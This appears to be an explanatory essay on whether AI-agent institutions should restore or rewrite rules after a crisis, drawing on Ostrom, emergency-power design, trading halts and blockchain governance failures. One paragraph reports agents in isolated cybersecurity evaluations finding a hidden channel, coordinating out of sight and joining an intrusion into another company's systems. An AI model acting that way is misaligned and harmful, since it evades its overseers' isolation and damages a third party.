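# When an AI-run institution should rewrite its rules after a crisis, and when it should restore them

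## What an AI-run institution is and what it can do after a shock

An AI-run institution is a set of rules that AI agents apply, and at least partly make, for a group whose members interact repeatedly. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions, such as running code, sending messages, and spending money or computing time. Researchers now run such agents in groups that share a resource, such as a budget, a pool of computers or the fish in a simulated lake. The groups need rules for sharing it, and eventually something happens that nobody anticipated when the rules were adopted. The group, or the people responsible for it, must then decide whether to restore the old rules once the trouble has passed or adopt different ones.

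Human communities have faced that decision for centuries over pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. Much of the vocabulary for it comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012), who studied how people govern common-pool resources. A common-pool resource, such as a lake, is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. A shared computing budget has the second feature, and it also has the first if access controls are loose.

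### Rules, norms and equilibria

In Ostrom's tradition, an institution is the set of rules, written or not, that a group actually follows when it deals with a recurring problem. In everyday English the word often means an organisation, such as a bank or a university. *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020) separates rules on paper from rules in use. It also sets out a grammar, which Ostrom developed with Sue Crawford, for distinguishing rules from norms and habits. A full rule specifies which members it covers, what they must, may or must not do, under what conditions, and who punishes a breach. "An agent must not run more than four jobs at once during working hours, or the scheduler will suspend it for a day" is a rule. Without the suspension it would be a norm, because members would still think the conduct wrong but nobody would have the task of punishing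 it. Without the "must not" as well, it would be only a habit. An institution can therefore change while its written rules stay the same, for example if the scheduler stops suspending agents that exceed the limit.

In *The Rules of the Game*, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle (2016) contrasts two views of what makes rules hold. For the economist Douglass North, institutions are the rules of the game, which people devise and then play under. On the rival view, those rules are part of a wider equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that no member gains by abandoning alone while the others keep to it. The difference matters after a crisis. If institutions are only rules, repealing an emergency law brings the old institution back. If they are equilibria, repeal works only when members again find it in their interest to obey the old rules and punish violations, and the crisis may have changed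 those incentives. Restoration therefore has to mean returning to both the old rules and the behaviour that went with them.

A shock is a sudden change in resources, members, incentives or surroundings that the rules were not already handling. Drought is the standard example for a fishery or a canal. Groups of AI agents may also have their members changed suddenly while the rules stay the same, which rarely happens to villages. Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that operators can copy, replace or reconfigure agents, while many human institutions depend on lasting identities and reputations.

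### Three levels of rules

Suppose that ten agents share a monthly computing budget. "Each agent may use up to a tenth of the budget" is an operational rule, which governs daily conduct. "Any seven agents may vote to change that share" is a collective-choice rule, which sets who may change the operational rules and how. "Only the company that owns the computers may change the seven-vote requirement" is a constitutional rule, which sets who may change the collective-choice rules and how. The minimum coalition for a change is the smallest set of members whose agreement is enough to make it. In this example, the minimum coalition for changing the share is seven agents.

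McGinnis expects people to cooperate more on broad choices than on the details of who gets what, because self-interest is stronger in the details. He also describes "level-shifting", in which members who feel badly served at one level take the question to another. For example, an agent that has lost the vote on shares might campaign to lower the threshold from seven votes to five. Anyone judging a proposed rewrite should look for this. A proposal to halve every share and a proposal to let five agents halve the shares can arrive in the same crisis with the same justification, but the lower threshold will still affect every vote after the crisis ends.

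### How an institution lasts by changing

In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom recalls that in the late 1980s she and her colleagues gathered and coded many cases of shared resources. Some communities had kept their arrangements going for very long periods, and others had failed. To identify the successes, she used Shepsle's 1989 definition of a robust institution as one that has lasted a long time and whose members have devised and modified its operational rules under a set of higher-level rules. Under this definition, the higher-level rules may also change, but slowly.

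By this definition, an institution can last while its rules change. A fishing village has a robust institution if it changes its catch limit every few seasons through a procedure that has changed little in generations. If a headman bypasses the procedure and decrees a limit, the institution is in trouble even if the limit is a good one.

Ostrom also looked for specific rules that the surviving systems had in common, but after weeks of rereading cases and redoing statistics she had found none. The regularities she did find were more general and became her eight design principles, one of which is that most of the people affected by a rule can take part in changing it. If no particular catch limit or watering schedule explained survival, there is little reason to protect any one operational rule from change in a crisis. Her cases are human ones, however, and Törnberg argues that social science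 can only be a starting point for designing AI institutions, because nobody can assume that AI agents respond to rules as people do.

A designer who wants the higher-level rules of an AI-run institution to change slowly will probably have to build that slowness in. In a village, an assembly takes up everyone's working time, which discourages constant changes to the higher rules. Agents lose hardly any time this way. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) reports that one small call for research proposals drew close to a hundred from its agents, who can write a proposal with very little effort. Proposals to amend the rules could multiply in the same way.

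Alongside Shepsle's definition, Ostrom gives a newer one from the study of complex systems, in which robustness means maintaining some desired characteristics of a system while its parts or surroundings fluctuate. This is a weaker requirement than a stable equilibrium, which McGinnis defines as one where the outcome returns to its earlier state after a disturbance, because a robust institution only has to keep functioning. But somebody must decide which characteristics are desired, and much of a dispute over rewriting the rules can be an unstated disagreement about that decision. In a fishery, preserving the fish, keeping all the members and keeping equal shares are different aims, and a severe enough shock will bring them into conflict.

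### Institutions that AI agents run today

The AI Village is a group of agents, each with its own computer, that pursue long projects together and talk in a group chat (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*). A research initiative called AI Digest has run it every weekday since 1 April 2025. It began with four agents, and Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, counted 27, working eight hours a day.

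AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* describes how these agents improvised a voting method, a tie-break and a term of office within two days. The account comes from an AI model and carries a warning that it may contain mistakes. According to it, the human organisers told the agents to elect a leader who would choose the week's goal, and the agents worked out the procedure. They planned an online ballot form, which never appeared, and switched to approval voting in the chat, where a voter may back several candidates. Three candidates tied at nine approvals each, and the model DeepSeek-V3.2 won a quick runoff. The next day the screen still showed the instruction to elect a leader. Another model, GPT-5.1, ruled that the term lasted a week, not a day, so the group did not hold a second election.

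The agents are less good at following what they write down. Kozobarich found that they produce onboarding guides and lists of lessons learned, do not go back to them, and later rediscover the same lessons. These documents are rules only on paper, so restoring them after a crisis would bring back something the group had never followed.

Research societies of agents have more formal institutions. Asaria and colleagues run one called Research City, which has about ten thousand agents. A few hundred of them are principal investigators that compete for computing credit from a single pool. A human governor, the "mayor", opens a call with a budget, and each principal investigator in the invited labs either writes a proposal or declines with reasons. Three AI judges score every proposal separately, one for its method, one for its value and one for its boldness. The best proposals receive grants,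 and unspent credit returns to the pool. Successful projects earn a reputation, which the designers can show to the judges or withhold from them. Over several calls, the labs filed about 150 proposals and won a few dozen grants. After each call opened, no human acted until the first project reports came in. Törnberg runs a smaller institution, MoltJournal, which is a scientific journal for research agents. Its rules are written in a machine-readable constitution with numbered versions, so anyone who wants to restore last month's rules can look them up.

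The agents make a fair amount of the rules for daily conduct themselves, but do rather little of the rule-making at higher levels. Binksmith explains that in the AI Village, humans usually set the goal, decide which agents join or leave, and must approve messages to outsiders, although they seldom interfere with how the agents work. In Research City, the designers built the whole grant cycle, and the mayor controls the calls, the invitations, the review and the size of the pool. Asaria and colleagues observe that agents could rewrite the first three, because they are text, but could not enlarge the pool. The team has not yet run a call that asks the agents to improve the institution.

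Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, are more sceptical still. They list rules from the host platform, independent objectives, autonomy and scale among the defining features of an agent society, and they argue that no existing system has all the features. They note that the public record of Moltbook, a social network for agents, does not show whether an agent acted on its own decision or on its user's prompt. The same doubt applies whenever somebody presents a new rule as the will of the agents.

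The rule-making with the least human input was unauthorised. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, which were supposed to work in isolation, discovered a hidden channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to Törnberg, they developed shared conventions and a division of labour, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Asaria and colleagues list mailboxes, veto conventions, recruiter roles and cryptographic signatures among the agents' inventions. Agents can evidently build an institution without instructions, but it may not serve a purpose that anyone approved.

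### Five agents and a lake

A small experiment is easier to reason about than any of these. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, placed five agents at a simulated lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 fish a round, 35 in all. An agent that catches fewer draws on its savings, and if the savings do not cover the gap it drops out for good. The fish left in the lake double before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. With S for the stock, H for the total catch and C for the capacity, the stock in the next round is

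$$S_{t+1} = \min\big(C_{t+1},\ 2\,(S_t - H_t)\big).$$

The sustainable catch from a full lake is half its capacity, because the stock then grows back to full; anything more shrinks the stock. Every game starts with a full lake at capacity 100. In one version the capacity stays at 100, and in the others it falls by at most 15 a round to 65 or 56 and never recovers. The last column of the table shows what happens when all five agents keep taking 7 fish each from a lake that is full at the given capacity.

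| Capacity | Sustainable catch | Compared with the 35 needed | Stock if each agent keeps taking 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 15 to spare | 100 every round |
| 65 | 32.5 | 2.5 short | 65, 60, 50, 30: too few in the fourth round |
| 56 | 28 | 7 short | 56, 42, 14: too few in the third round |

At 65, all five can in principle survive because the good early rounds make up for the lean later ones, but supply over the whole game only just equals need. At 56, the lake can feed only four, however they fish, and keeping the fifth alive requires a store of resources from outside the lake.

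The agents govern the lake by writing laws as short computer programs, which a majority can pass and the group can later amend or repeal. Laws may set catch limits and penalties, move savings, or expel a member. These laws helped when fish were plentiful and mostly failed when fish were scarce. The agents control only this operational level. Rehm, the experimenter, set everything above it: the majority vote, the list of things a law may affect, and the checking program, which blocks any law that would create resources from nothing. These rules are unamendable, meaning the five agents cannot change them through the institution's own procedures.

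### Four responses

Suppose that in the good years the standing rule allows each agent 10 fish, or 50 in all, and that the capacity then starts to fall. The group can respond in four ways.

Restoration would bring back the limit of 10 and the fishing habits that went with it. That makes sense if the lake recovers. If its capacity has settled at 65, five agents that take 10 fish each from a full lake leave 15. Those grow to 30, and the agents empty the lake in the next round.

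A temporary measure departs from the standing rules and lapses unless the group renews it, for example a limit of 7 fish per member for three rounds. Its value depends on how early it starts. If the lake's capacity drops as fast as Rehm's settings allow, through 85 and 70 to the floor, three rounds at 7 fish per member leave the lake full when capacity reaches the floor, while three rounds at 10 leave only 40 fish.

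Sometimes the group already has a conditional rule, a standing rule with the adjustment built in. Ostrom's chapter in Ingram and Hong describes herders who have a recognised claim to backup pasture in seasons when their home territory faces dire scarcity, so they don't have to amend their rules in a drought. At the lake, such a rule could allow each agent a tenth of the current capacity: 10 fish at first, then 6.5 or 5.6 at the floor. The total catch is always half the capacity, so the lake refills. But both reduced shares are less than the 7 fish each agent needs. (The checking program would intervene at this point, because it raises any catch limit that would leave an agent short even after counting its savings.) A conditional rule also depends on how well its authors foresaw what would happen. Greif and Laitin accept that people can make an arrangement depend on future events, in which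 case the change is part of the equilibrium. But they think that when conditions shift, it is more realistic to model institutions whose members did not foresee the long-term consequences.

The remaining response is a rewrite, which replaces one or more standing rules without setting a date to restore them. The five agents could create a common treasury while fish are still plentiful, or reduce the membership to four at 7 fish each, for a total of exactly 28. If fewer of the institution's rules were unamendable, they could also change how many votes a law needs.

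In practice these responses overlap. A group may begin with a temporary limit, use that time to learn whether the capacity is still falling, and only then rewrite its rules. If it instead renews the limit each time it lapses, it has rewritten the rule without deciding to. Waiting can also deplete the lake. Once the capacity has settled at 56, two more rounds at 7 fish each bring a full lake down to 14.

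## Limiting the damage with temporary measures and emergency powers

When a shock arrives, a group has to act before it knows how long the shock will last, so its first step is usually a measure that ends by itself. At Rehm's lake, cutting the catch limit unnecessarily does much less harm than failing to cut it when the lake's capacity has fallen. Suppose the five agents cut their limit from 10 fish each to 7 for three rounds, and the capacity turns out never to have fallen. They have given up 15 fish a round, or 45 in all, and the lake is still full. If they instead keep the limit of 10 after the capacity has settled at 65, they empty the lake in two rounds.

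The end date also changes who has to win the next vote. In the group of ten agents that share a computing budget, changing the shares takes seven votes. If seven agents adopt a cut as a standing rule, any four who come to like it can block its repeal. If the cut lapses after a week, its supporters need seven votes to renew it.

A temporary measure should therefore state its trigger, its scope, its end date and who may renew it. For the ten agents it might read: "If less than 40% of the month's budget remains on the 15th, the scheduler halves every agent's share for 72 hours. All other rules stay in force. Seven agents may extend the cut once, for another 72 hours." With a vaguer trigger, whoever holds the power would also decide when it applies. The second sentence matters because members in a hurry may pass an unrelated change along with the urgent one.

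### Rules that already provide for bad years

A group with a conditional rule doesn't need to vote on an emergency measure. On 29 May 1435, 84 farmers who drew water from two canals near Valencia, in Spain, met in a monastery to approve regulations for sharing it in good years and bad. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, describes how such rules work on the canals fed by the river Turia. The farmers' own officials declare which of three conditions holds:

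- In years of abundance, which are fairly rare, farmers take as much water as they need whenever there is any in their canal.
- In seasonal low water, the usual condition, they take turns in a fixed order from the head of the canal to its tail. Each may take what the crops require but may not waste any, and a farmer who isn't ready when the water arrives waits for the next rotation.
- In extraordinary drought, the crops in greatest need come first. At the start the farmers are expected to limit themselves. As the drought continues, the canal's elected executive, the syndic, increasingly decides how long each of them may draw water.

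The syndic's power grows with the emergency, but a water court reviews the syndic's decisions every week, and the syndic must own and farm land on the same canal. In Murcia, when officials declare a drought, they post a new schedule for each rotation, about every two weeks, listing which crops have priority and any special rules. Each schedule expires when its rotation ends.

*Encounters with the moral economy of water* (Trawick, Ortega-Reig and Palau-Salvador, 2014) describes how Valencia's irrigation rules worked during the drought that began in 2005, the worst in fifty years. The reservoirs fell to half their normal level, and the river authority told the farmers to halve their use. The syndics quickly agreed on a traditional procedure called *la dobla*, which lengthened the watering cycle from one week to two. Moncada, the largest canal community, took the whole river one week, and the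 others took it the next. The arrangement lasted until the drought ended three years later. In most of the system, every field still received river water equally often, which the farmers regard as the core of fairness.

Moncada also limited its orange trees, which tolerate dry soil, to one watering every 45 days, without holding a vote. The farmers accepted this partly because the restriction was traditional and most of them grew some oranges, so nearly everyone shared the loss. Many also had wells. Farmers largely obeyed the rules. Among more than 9,800 irrigators, Moncada's own water court dealt with 16 complaints of theft in six drought years, compared with 8 in six normal years.

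A drought measure can still become permanent. Around 1980, after new dams had changed the river's flow, Valencia's canal communities agreed among themselves to use a variant of *la dobla* routinely in every dry season, as the river authority had suggested. Because they made the change by agreement, they knew they were changing a standing rule, unlike a group that keeps renewing a temporary limit.

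Herders in Kenya apply the same idea to land. *A Century of Institutions and Ecology in East Africa's Rangelands* (Mwangi and Ostrom, 2009) reports that before colonial rule, each Maasai neighbourhood kept one pasture for the early and middle dry season and another for its last weeks. Elders enforced the division and forbade permanent settlement on either pasture. The Boran herders of Isiolo County go further and reserve some land for drought alone. WOCAT's *Dedha grazing system as a natural resource management technology* describes large assemblies, attended by elders, that plan the use of wet-season, dry-season and reserve pastures.

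The condition for opening the reserve differs from place to place. Langat (2016) reports that Kinna's reserve is for times when two wet seasons in a row have brought too little rain. Elsewhere in the county, the elders use their judgement to decide when to open a flood plain that serves as a refuge. *Evolving Customary Institutions in the Drylands* (Tari and Pattison, 2014) explains that this is hard because nobody knows how long a drought will last, and owners press the elders to open the land as their animals weaken. A wrong decision can end the livelihood of a family with a moderate herd. A fixed trigger such as Kinna's gives the elders a rule to cite when their neighbours plead with them, but it cannot account for a drought that is unusual in some other way.

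A reserve is also useless if people graze it in ordinary years. Tari and Pattison found that the elders were losing control. When the elders fined herders, the herders appealed to the police and to government-appointed chiefs, who did not recognise the fines. Outside groups also grazed the reserves, so the locals had little reason to spare them. A group of agents with a reserve of computing credit would face the same problem. If the scheduler releases the reserve in every busy week, none will be left when the budget collapses.

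Conditional rules work best against familiar trouble. Anderies, Janssen and Ostrom (2003), in *Design Principles for Robustness of Institutions in Social-Ecological Systems*, argue that communities well adapted to a stable pattern of disturbance may be fragile when something new happens. For example, a road can draw people away to better work, leaving too few to maintain the irrigation canals. A rule that takes effect only in a drought would not address that labor shortage.

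### Trading halts

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading when prices move too far. The trigger is a numerical threshold, so trading can stop before people agree on what went wrong.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%. According to Connault's *Price Discovery During Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*, the industry adopted market-wide trading halts the next year to give traders time to obtain and assess information. Trading stopped under these rules once in 1997 and not again until March 2020. That month, according to People's Pundit Daily (2020), a 7% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stopped it for another 15, and a 20% fall closed the market for the day. The two shorter halts did not apply after 3:25 p.m.

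A much shorter pause helped in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Much of the selling was in the E-Mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, one seller's program sold about 35,000 of these contracts in 13 minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling then eased, buying picked up and the price began to recover. The program went on selling until 2:51, so the pause had not removed the source of the trouble. According to CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, the pause worked because it let other traders enter, change or cancel orders. That June, regulators also approved five-minute halts for any individual share whose price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes, according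 to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

China introduced a market-wide trading halt on Monday, 4 January 2016, and withdrew it within the week. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, trading stopped for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5% in either direction, and for the day if it moved 7%. On the Monday the index fell 5%. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reports that after trading resumed, the fall took seven minutes to reach 7%. On the Thursday it took one minute. The German broadcaster DW reported that the regulator suspended the mechanism from the following day. The regulator said the halts had amplified the market's swings.

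The likely explanation is the small gap between the two levels. After the first American halt, the market has to fall another six percentage points to trigger the next one, which also lasts only 15 minutes. Chinese investors had two points left before they could no longer sell that day, and the first halt gave them 15 minutes to consider this. The trigger was also too sensitive for the Chinese market. BOFIT notes that the rule would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer.

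The American design has critics too. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, a study of the four halts of March 2020, found wider price swings just after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen hardest. It concluded that the halts were stabilising overall. WFE, the exchanges' trade body, which has an interest in the answer, found that traders held back before those halts, the opposite of what happened in China. But in a theoretical model by Chen and co-authors, described by MIT Sloan, merely having a circuit breaker generally lowers share prices. On this evidence, whether a halt calms a market or provokes a rush may depend on how confident traders are of getting back in.

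Agents can calculate exactly how close they are to a lockout, so a designer should expect them to react to it. Suppose the scheduler freezes all spending for the rest of the month once 20% of the budget is left. As the budget approaches that level, every agent has a reason to spend its share before the others do. A short pause removes that reason if each agent is certain to receive its remaining share afterward. The pause must also be long enough for somebody to act. Five seconds was enough for traders who used software, but an engineer who must read the agents' logs will need hours.

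### Emergency powers in constitutions

A trading halt only stops activity, but after an attack or a disaster, governments want powers to act, such as by detaining suspects or seizing supplies. Those who receive such powers may not want to give them up. Ackerman (2004), an American legal scholar, addressed this problem in *The Emergency Constitution*, an article on terrorism. He thought a stable democracy was unlikely to be too weak in the weeks after an attack, and worried instead that its government would become too strong for years afterwards.

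Under Ackerman's scheme, the executive could act alone for a week if the legislature was in session, and for at most two weeks if it was not. The emergency would then lapse unless the legislature renewed it, and each renewal would need a larger majority than the one before. The last two columns of the table apply the same percentages to small groups of agents.

| Period | Approval needed | Votes among ten agents | Votes among five |
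|---|---|---|---|
| First one or two weeks | None (executive alone) | 0 | 0 |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 6 | 3 |
| Next two months | 60% | 6 | 3 |
| Next two months | 70% | 7 | 4 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 8 | 4 |

At the last stage, just over a fifth of the legislators can end the emergency. Ackerman expected this prospect to restrain the executive from the beginning, since it would soon need its opponents' votes. The majority required for a new emergency would come down only gradually, by the same two-monthly steps, to guard against letting one emergency lapse and declaring another the next day. Ackerman contrasts his scheme with Israel's, where a simple majority can renew an emergency year after year and one had been in force since the state was founded.

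In a small group, some of the steps require the same number of votes. Among ten agents, a simple majority and 60% are both six. If changing the shares normally takes seven votes, six agents could keep an emergency cut going for months even though they could never have adopted it as a standing rule. Renewing an emergency measure should therefore take at least as many votes as making it a standing rule. The scheme also depends on members disagreeing. Ackerman thought that 80% support could not last in a modern society because its members are too divided, but ten copies of one model may well agree every time.

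Legislators can judge whether to renew emergency powers only if they know how the government has used them, and the government controls that information. So Ackerman would give the opposition a majority on the oversight committees and give those committees immediate access to all documents. An inquiry, also with an opposition majority, would report within a year of the emergency's end. A group of agents could do something similar by sending the full log of every emergency action to the members that had voted against it.

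An older model comes from the Roman Republic. When the Senate called for a dictator, the consuls, Rome's chief magistrates, appointed one but could not choose themselves. A dictator served for at most six months, with no renewal. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years and says that none broke this rule. They had wide military and police powers, but they could not start an offensive war and still depended on the Senate for money. Ackerman considers the model impractical today, because a modern country would not want to replace an experienced leader during a crisis. That objection has less force for AI agents, which an operator can swap in minutes. If the agent that declares an emergency can never run it, as with the consuls, it gains nothing by declaring one too readily.

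Ackerman concedes that a ready-made emergency procedure may tempt officials to use it for moderate crises. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found evidence of misuse in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), which compares countries' emergency provisions with what happened after natural disasters. About nine in ten constitutions have such provisions. For disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. This surprised Bjørnskov and Voigt, who think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to extend their power. They also found that basic rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. The comparison cannot rule out that countries with strong emergency powers differ in other ways that increase deaths, but it does not support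 the common assumption that giving the executive more power in an emergency saves lives.

Some constitutions also forbid amendments during a crisis, though these bans don't cover every crisis. Article 169 of Spain's constitution forbids starting an amendment in wartime or during a state of alarm, emergency or siege. In Belgium, article 196 forbids starting or continuing one in wartime, or when parliament cannot meet freely on Belgian territory. The ban in France's article 89 applies when the integrity of the national territory is in jeopardy. An ordinary state of emergency doesn't meet that test, so President François Hollande was able to propose an amendment during the one that followed the Paris attacks of November 2015. He dropped it the following March because the two houses of parliament could not agree on a text.

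For an AI-run institution, a ban like Spain's would suit the collective-choice and constitutional rules. The agents could still halve the shares in a crisis, but they could not lower the number of votes needed to do so. However, a crisis sometimes starts in the higher-level rules, and then the ban delays the repair. The ban can also give members who oppose an amendment a reason to prolong the emergency. The emergency therefore needs a firm end date, and someone outside the group needs the power to correct faults that the members are barred from correcting.

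### Compound and Beanstalk

Two failures on blockchains show what happens when software enforces such procedures exactly as written. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. Some projects run on blockchains as programs whose rules users can change by vote.

Compound is a lending service of this kind, and holders of its token, COMP, vote on changes to its programs. At the end of September 2021, an upgrade they had approved took effect with an error that made the service pay some users far more COMP in rewards than it owed them. The error put about 280,000 COMP at risk, then worth some $80 million. Everyone could see the problem within hours, but a repair would take at least a week, because a proposal had to go through two days of review, three days of voting and a further two-day delay. On 3 October, while the repair was pending, somebody triggered a public function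 that refilled the faulty program from Compound's reserve. This put roughly another 200,000 COMP at risk, worth more than $60 million.

The delay exists to give users time to inspect a change and withdraw their money if they dislike it. Compound also gave a small group of trusted members the emergency power to pause new deposits, borrowing and some other operations without a vote. That power did not cover the payment of rewards.

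Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to hold the value of one dollar, had an emergency procedure that let a proposal take effect one day after submission if two thirds of the votes supported it. An emergency proposal could do anything an ordinary one could. On 16 April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the project's assets to the attacker. The next day the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans, which require no collateral and are repaid within the transaction that takes them out. Depositing the money in Beanstalk gave the attacker more than two thirds of the votes. The programs carried out the emergency procedure as written, and in the same transaction the attacker passed the proposal, collected the assets and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $76 million.

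Compound's procedure was too slow and Beanstalk's was too fast. The better remedy for both is to separate the power to pause things from the power to change them. An emergency route should be able to pause payments, transfers and rule changes at once, while moving assets, altering shares or votes, and expelling members should all go through the slow procedure. Compound's trusted members could then have stopped the rewards on the first day and let the repair take its week. Beanstalk's attacker could have frozen the project for a time, which would have inconvenienced its users but earned the attacker nothing. Choosing a speed in between would not have solved either problem, because a three-day route would still have let Compound's rewards drain away for three days, and Beanstalk's thief could have waited three days as easily as one. Counting only votes that members held before a proposal appeared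 would have stopped the flash loan, but not a thief who could afford to buy votes in advance and hold them.

But a pause can do harm. If Rehm's agents stopped fishing for one round, each would lose 7 fish from its savings, and any agent with less than that would drop out for good, without the group having voted to expel it. The emergency route at the lake should therefore freeze transfers, expulsions and new laws, but let each agent keep catching the 7 fish it needs. At a capacity of 56, this gives the agents little time, so they must start finding out immediately whether the lost capacity will return.

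## Telling a passing shock from a lasting change

A temporary measure gives the group time to find out what went wrong. The group should first check whether members followed the rule, then whether the resource, the incentives or the members have changed, and finally whether the change will last.

Suppose the ten agents' shared budget runs out on the 20th of the month. If the scheduler's log shows that two agents ran far more jobs than their shares allowed, the group can't yet tell whether the rule works and should start by enforcing it. If every agent kept to its share and the budget still ran out, the rule was wrong for the conditions. The company may have cut the budget, for example, while the scheduler was still calculating shares from the old figure. If all or nearly all the agents break a rule they used to obey, their reasons for obeying it have probably changed, and stricter enforcement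 may only hide that for a while.

### What changed

Anderies and colleagues list where trouble can start: the resource, its users, the people who make and carry out the rules, the canals and rules, and outside forces such as weather or prices. They include slow, unnoticed changes as well as sudden ones.

A change in the resource is easy to misread. Before the Northern cod fishery collapsed, government scientists used a model and highly aggregated data to argue that the catch was within the sustainable maximum. The fishers, who could see the size of the fish in their nets, argued that the fishery was in grave danger. A group should therefore keep at least one measure that is independent of the model used to set its quota, and preferably outside the control of the agents who benefit from the quota.

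Incentives can change while the resource stays the same, so someone who looks only at the resource can miss the cause of a decline. In Taiwan, farmers paid fees to local irrigation associations, which maintained the canals. In 1993 the government agreed to pay the fees for them. Anderies and colleagues report that farmers then volunteered less and attended less to their canals, maintenance declined steeply, and water became more expensive to supply. In Himachal Pradesh, in India, some farmers began to earn good money away from the farm, so they gave up more income for each day of canal work, and the canal mattered less to them.

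The members can change too, most completely when a company upgrades the model behind all its agents. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) gives some idea of how much this can matter. The study organized groups of agents according to seven historical forms of government and tested each design with three models on 23 office tasks, such as drafting emails and managing calendars. In the design based on Tang China, one office plans, a second can send the plan back for revision, and six ministries carry it out in parallel. This design had the highest score of any with MiniMax M2.5 (88.2%) and the lowest of any with Gemini 2.5 Flash (27.2%).

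With a third model, Kimi K2.5, the Tang design scored 21.6%. According to the records, this was because the reviewing office rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the step limit without an approval. The same review rule had worked well with MiniMax. Kimi did best under a design based on the Mongol Empire, and Gemini under one based on Japan's Edo period.

These figures come from a single run of each combination, and the models come from different companies, so successive versions of one model may differ less. The effect also depends on the work. On a second set of 104 harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst arrangement for each model shrank from nearly 60 percentage points to between 8 and 12. Even so, an operator should treat a model upgrade as a lasting change, because the old model will not come back by itself and the agents may never settle down.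 If the operator still has the old model, it can run both versions on the same tasks under the same rules. If only the new one fails, the upgrade is the likely cause.

### Two lakes with 56 fish

Rehm's experiments lower the lake's capacity, but the same equation covers a shock, such as a brief spell of pollution, that kills fish without changing the capacity. Suppose the standing rule allows 7 fish each, 35 in all, and a count finds 56 fish where there used to be 100.

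If the capacity is still 100, the group should restore the old rule, but not immediately. A catch of 35 is sustainable only if the stock is at least 70, because the 35 fish left behind then double to 70 again. From 56, a catch of 35 takes the stock to 42 and then to 14, which is too few for a third catch of 35. If the group takes only 20 fish in the first round, the remaining 36 grow to 72, and the group can return to the old quota. Each agent would catch 4 fish in the first round and draw 3 from its savings.

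If the capacity itself has fallen to 56, the sustainable catch is 28, so a return to 35 cannot last and the group needs a different rule. The table shows the stock round by round in both cases.

| Total catch | Stock if capacity is still 100 | Stock if capacity is now 56 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 every round | 56, 42, 14 | 56, 42, 14 |
| 20 once, then 35 | 56, 72, 74, 78, 86, 100 | 56, 56, 42, 14 |

As long as the agents keep taking 35 fish, the stock declines along the same path in both lakes, so they can't learn which lake they have. If they take 20 for one round, the count is 72 in one lake and 56 in the other. Any catch below 28 would let them tell the lakes apart, because it leaves enough fish to grow past 56 if the lake has room for them. A cut to 30 would slow the decline, but the count would still be the same in both lakes. The size of a temporary cut therefore affects both what the group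 can learn and how many fish it saves.

Rehm's agents have an advantage here because their laws can read the lake's capacity directly, while the managers of a real fishery have to estimate it.

### How fast the evidence builds up

Real evidence is noisier than this. Suppose the agents also count young fish before each round. If the shock is passing, the count is poor in 40% of rounds, and if the capacity has fallen for good, it is poor in 80%. A poor count is then twice as likely under a lasting change, so each one doubles the odds of that explanation. If the group begins with a 20% chance that the change is lasting, or odds of 1 to 4, the probability after *n* poor counts in a row is

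$$p_n = \frac{2^n}{2^n + 4}.$$

The probability that the change is lasting is then 33% after one poor count, 50% after two, 67% after three, 80% after four and 89% after five. A good count is three times as likely if the shock is passing, so a good count after three poor ones would lower the probability from 67% to 40%.

The lake's stock falls faster than this. At a catch of 35, the lake can no longer feed the agents in the third round, when they have seen three poor counts and the probability is 67%. The longer they wait, the more of their saved fish they need to restore the stock. If the capacity is still 100, getting the stock back to 70 takes 14 fish from their savings when they act at a stock of 56. It takes 28 at a stock of 42, and 84 at a stock of 14, because they must then stop fishing altogether for two rounds.

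A good test provides as much evidence as several rounds of observation. A result that is sixteen times as likely under a lasting change as under a passing shock raises the probability of a lasting change from 20% to 80%, which would otherwise take four poor counts. The probability that justifies a rewrite depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, but a cut that does little harm and can be reversed makes sense at a much lower probability.

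A group can automate the watching with a cumulative-sum alarm. The alarm keeps a running total, which goes up after a reading that is more likely if something has changed and down after one that is less likely. The total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period cannot build up credit against bad news. In symbols,

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\ W_{n-1} + \log_2 \frac{P(x_n \mid \text{change})}{P(x_n \mid \text{no change})}\right),$$

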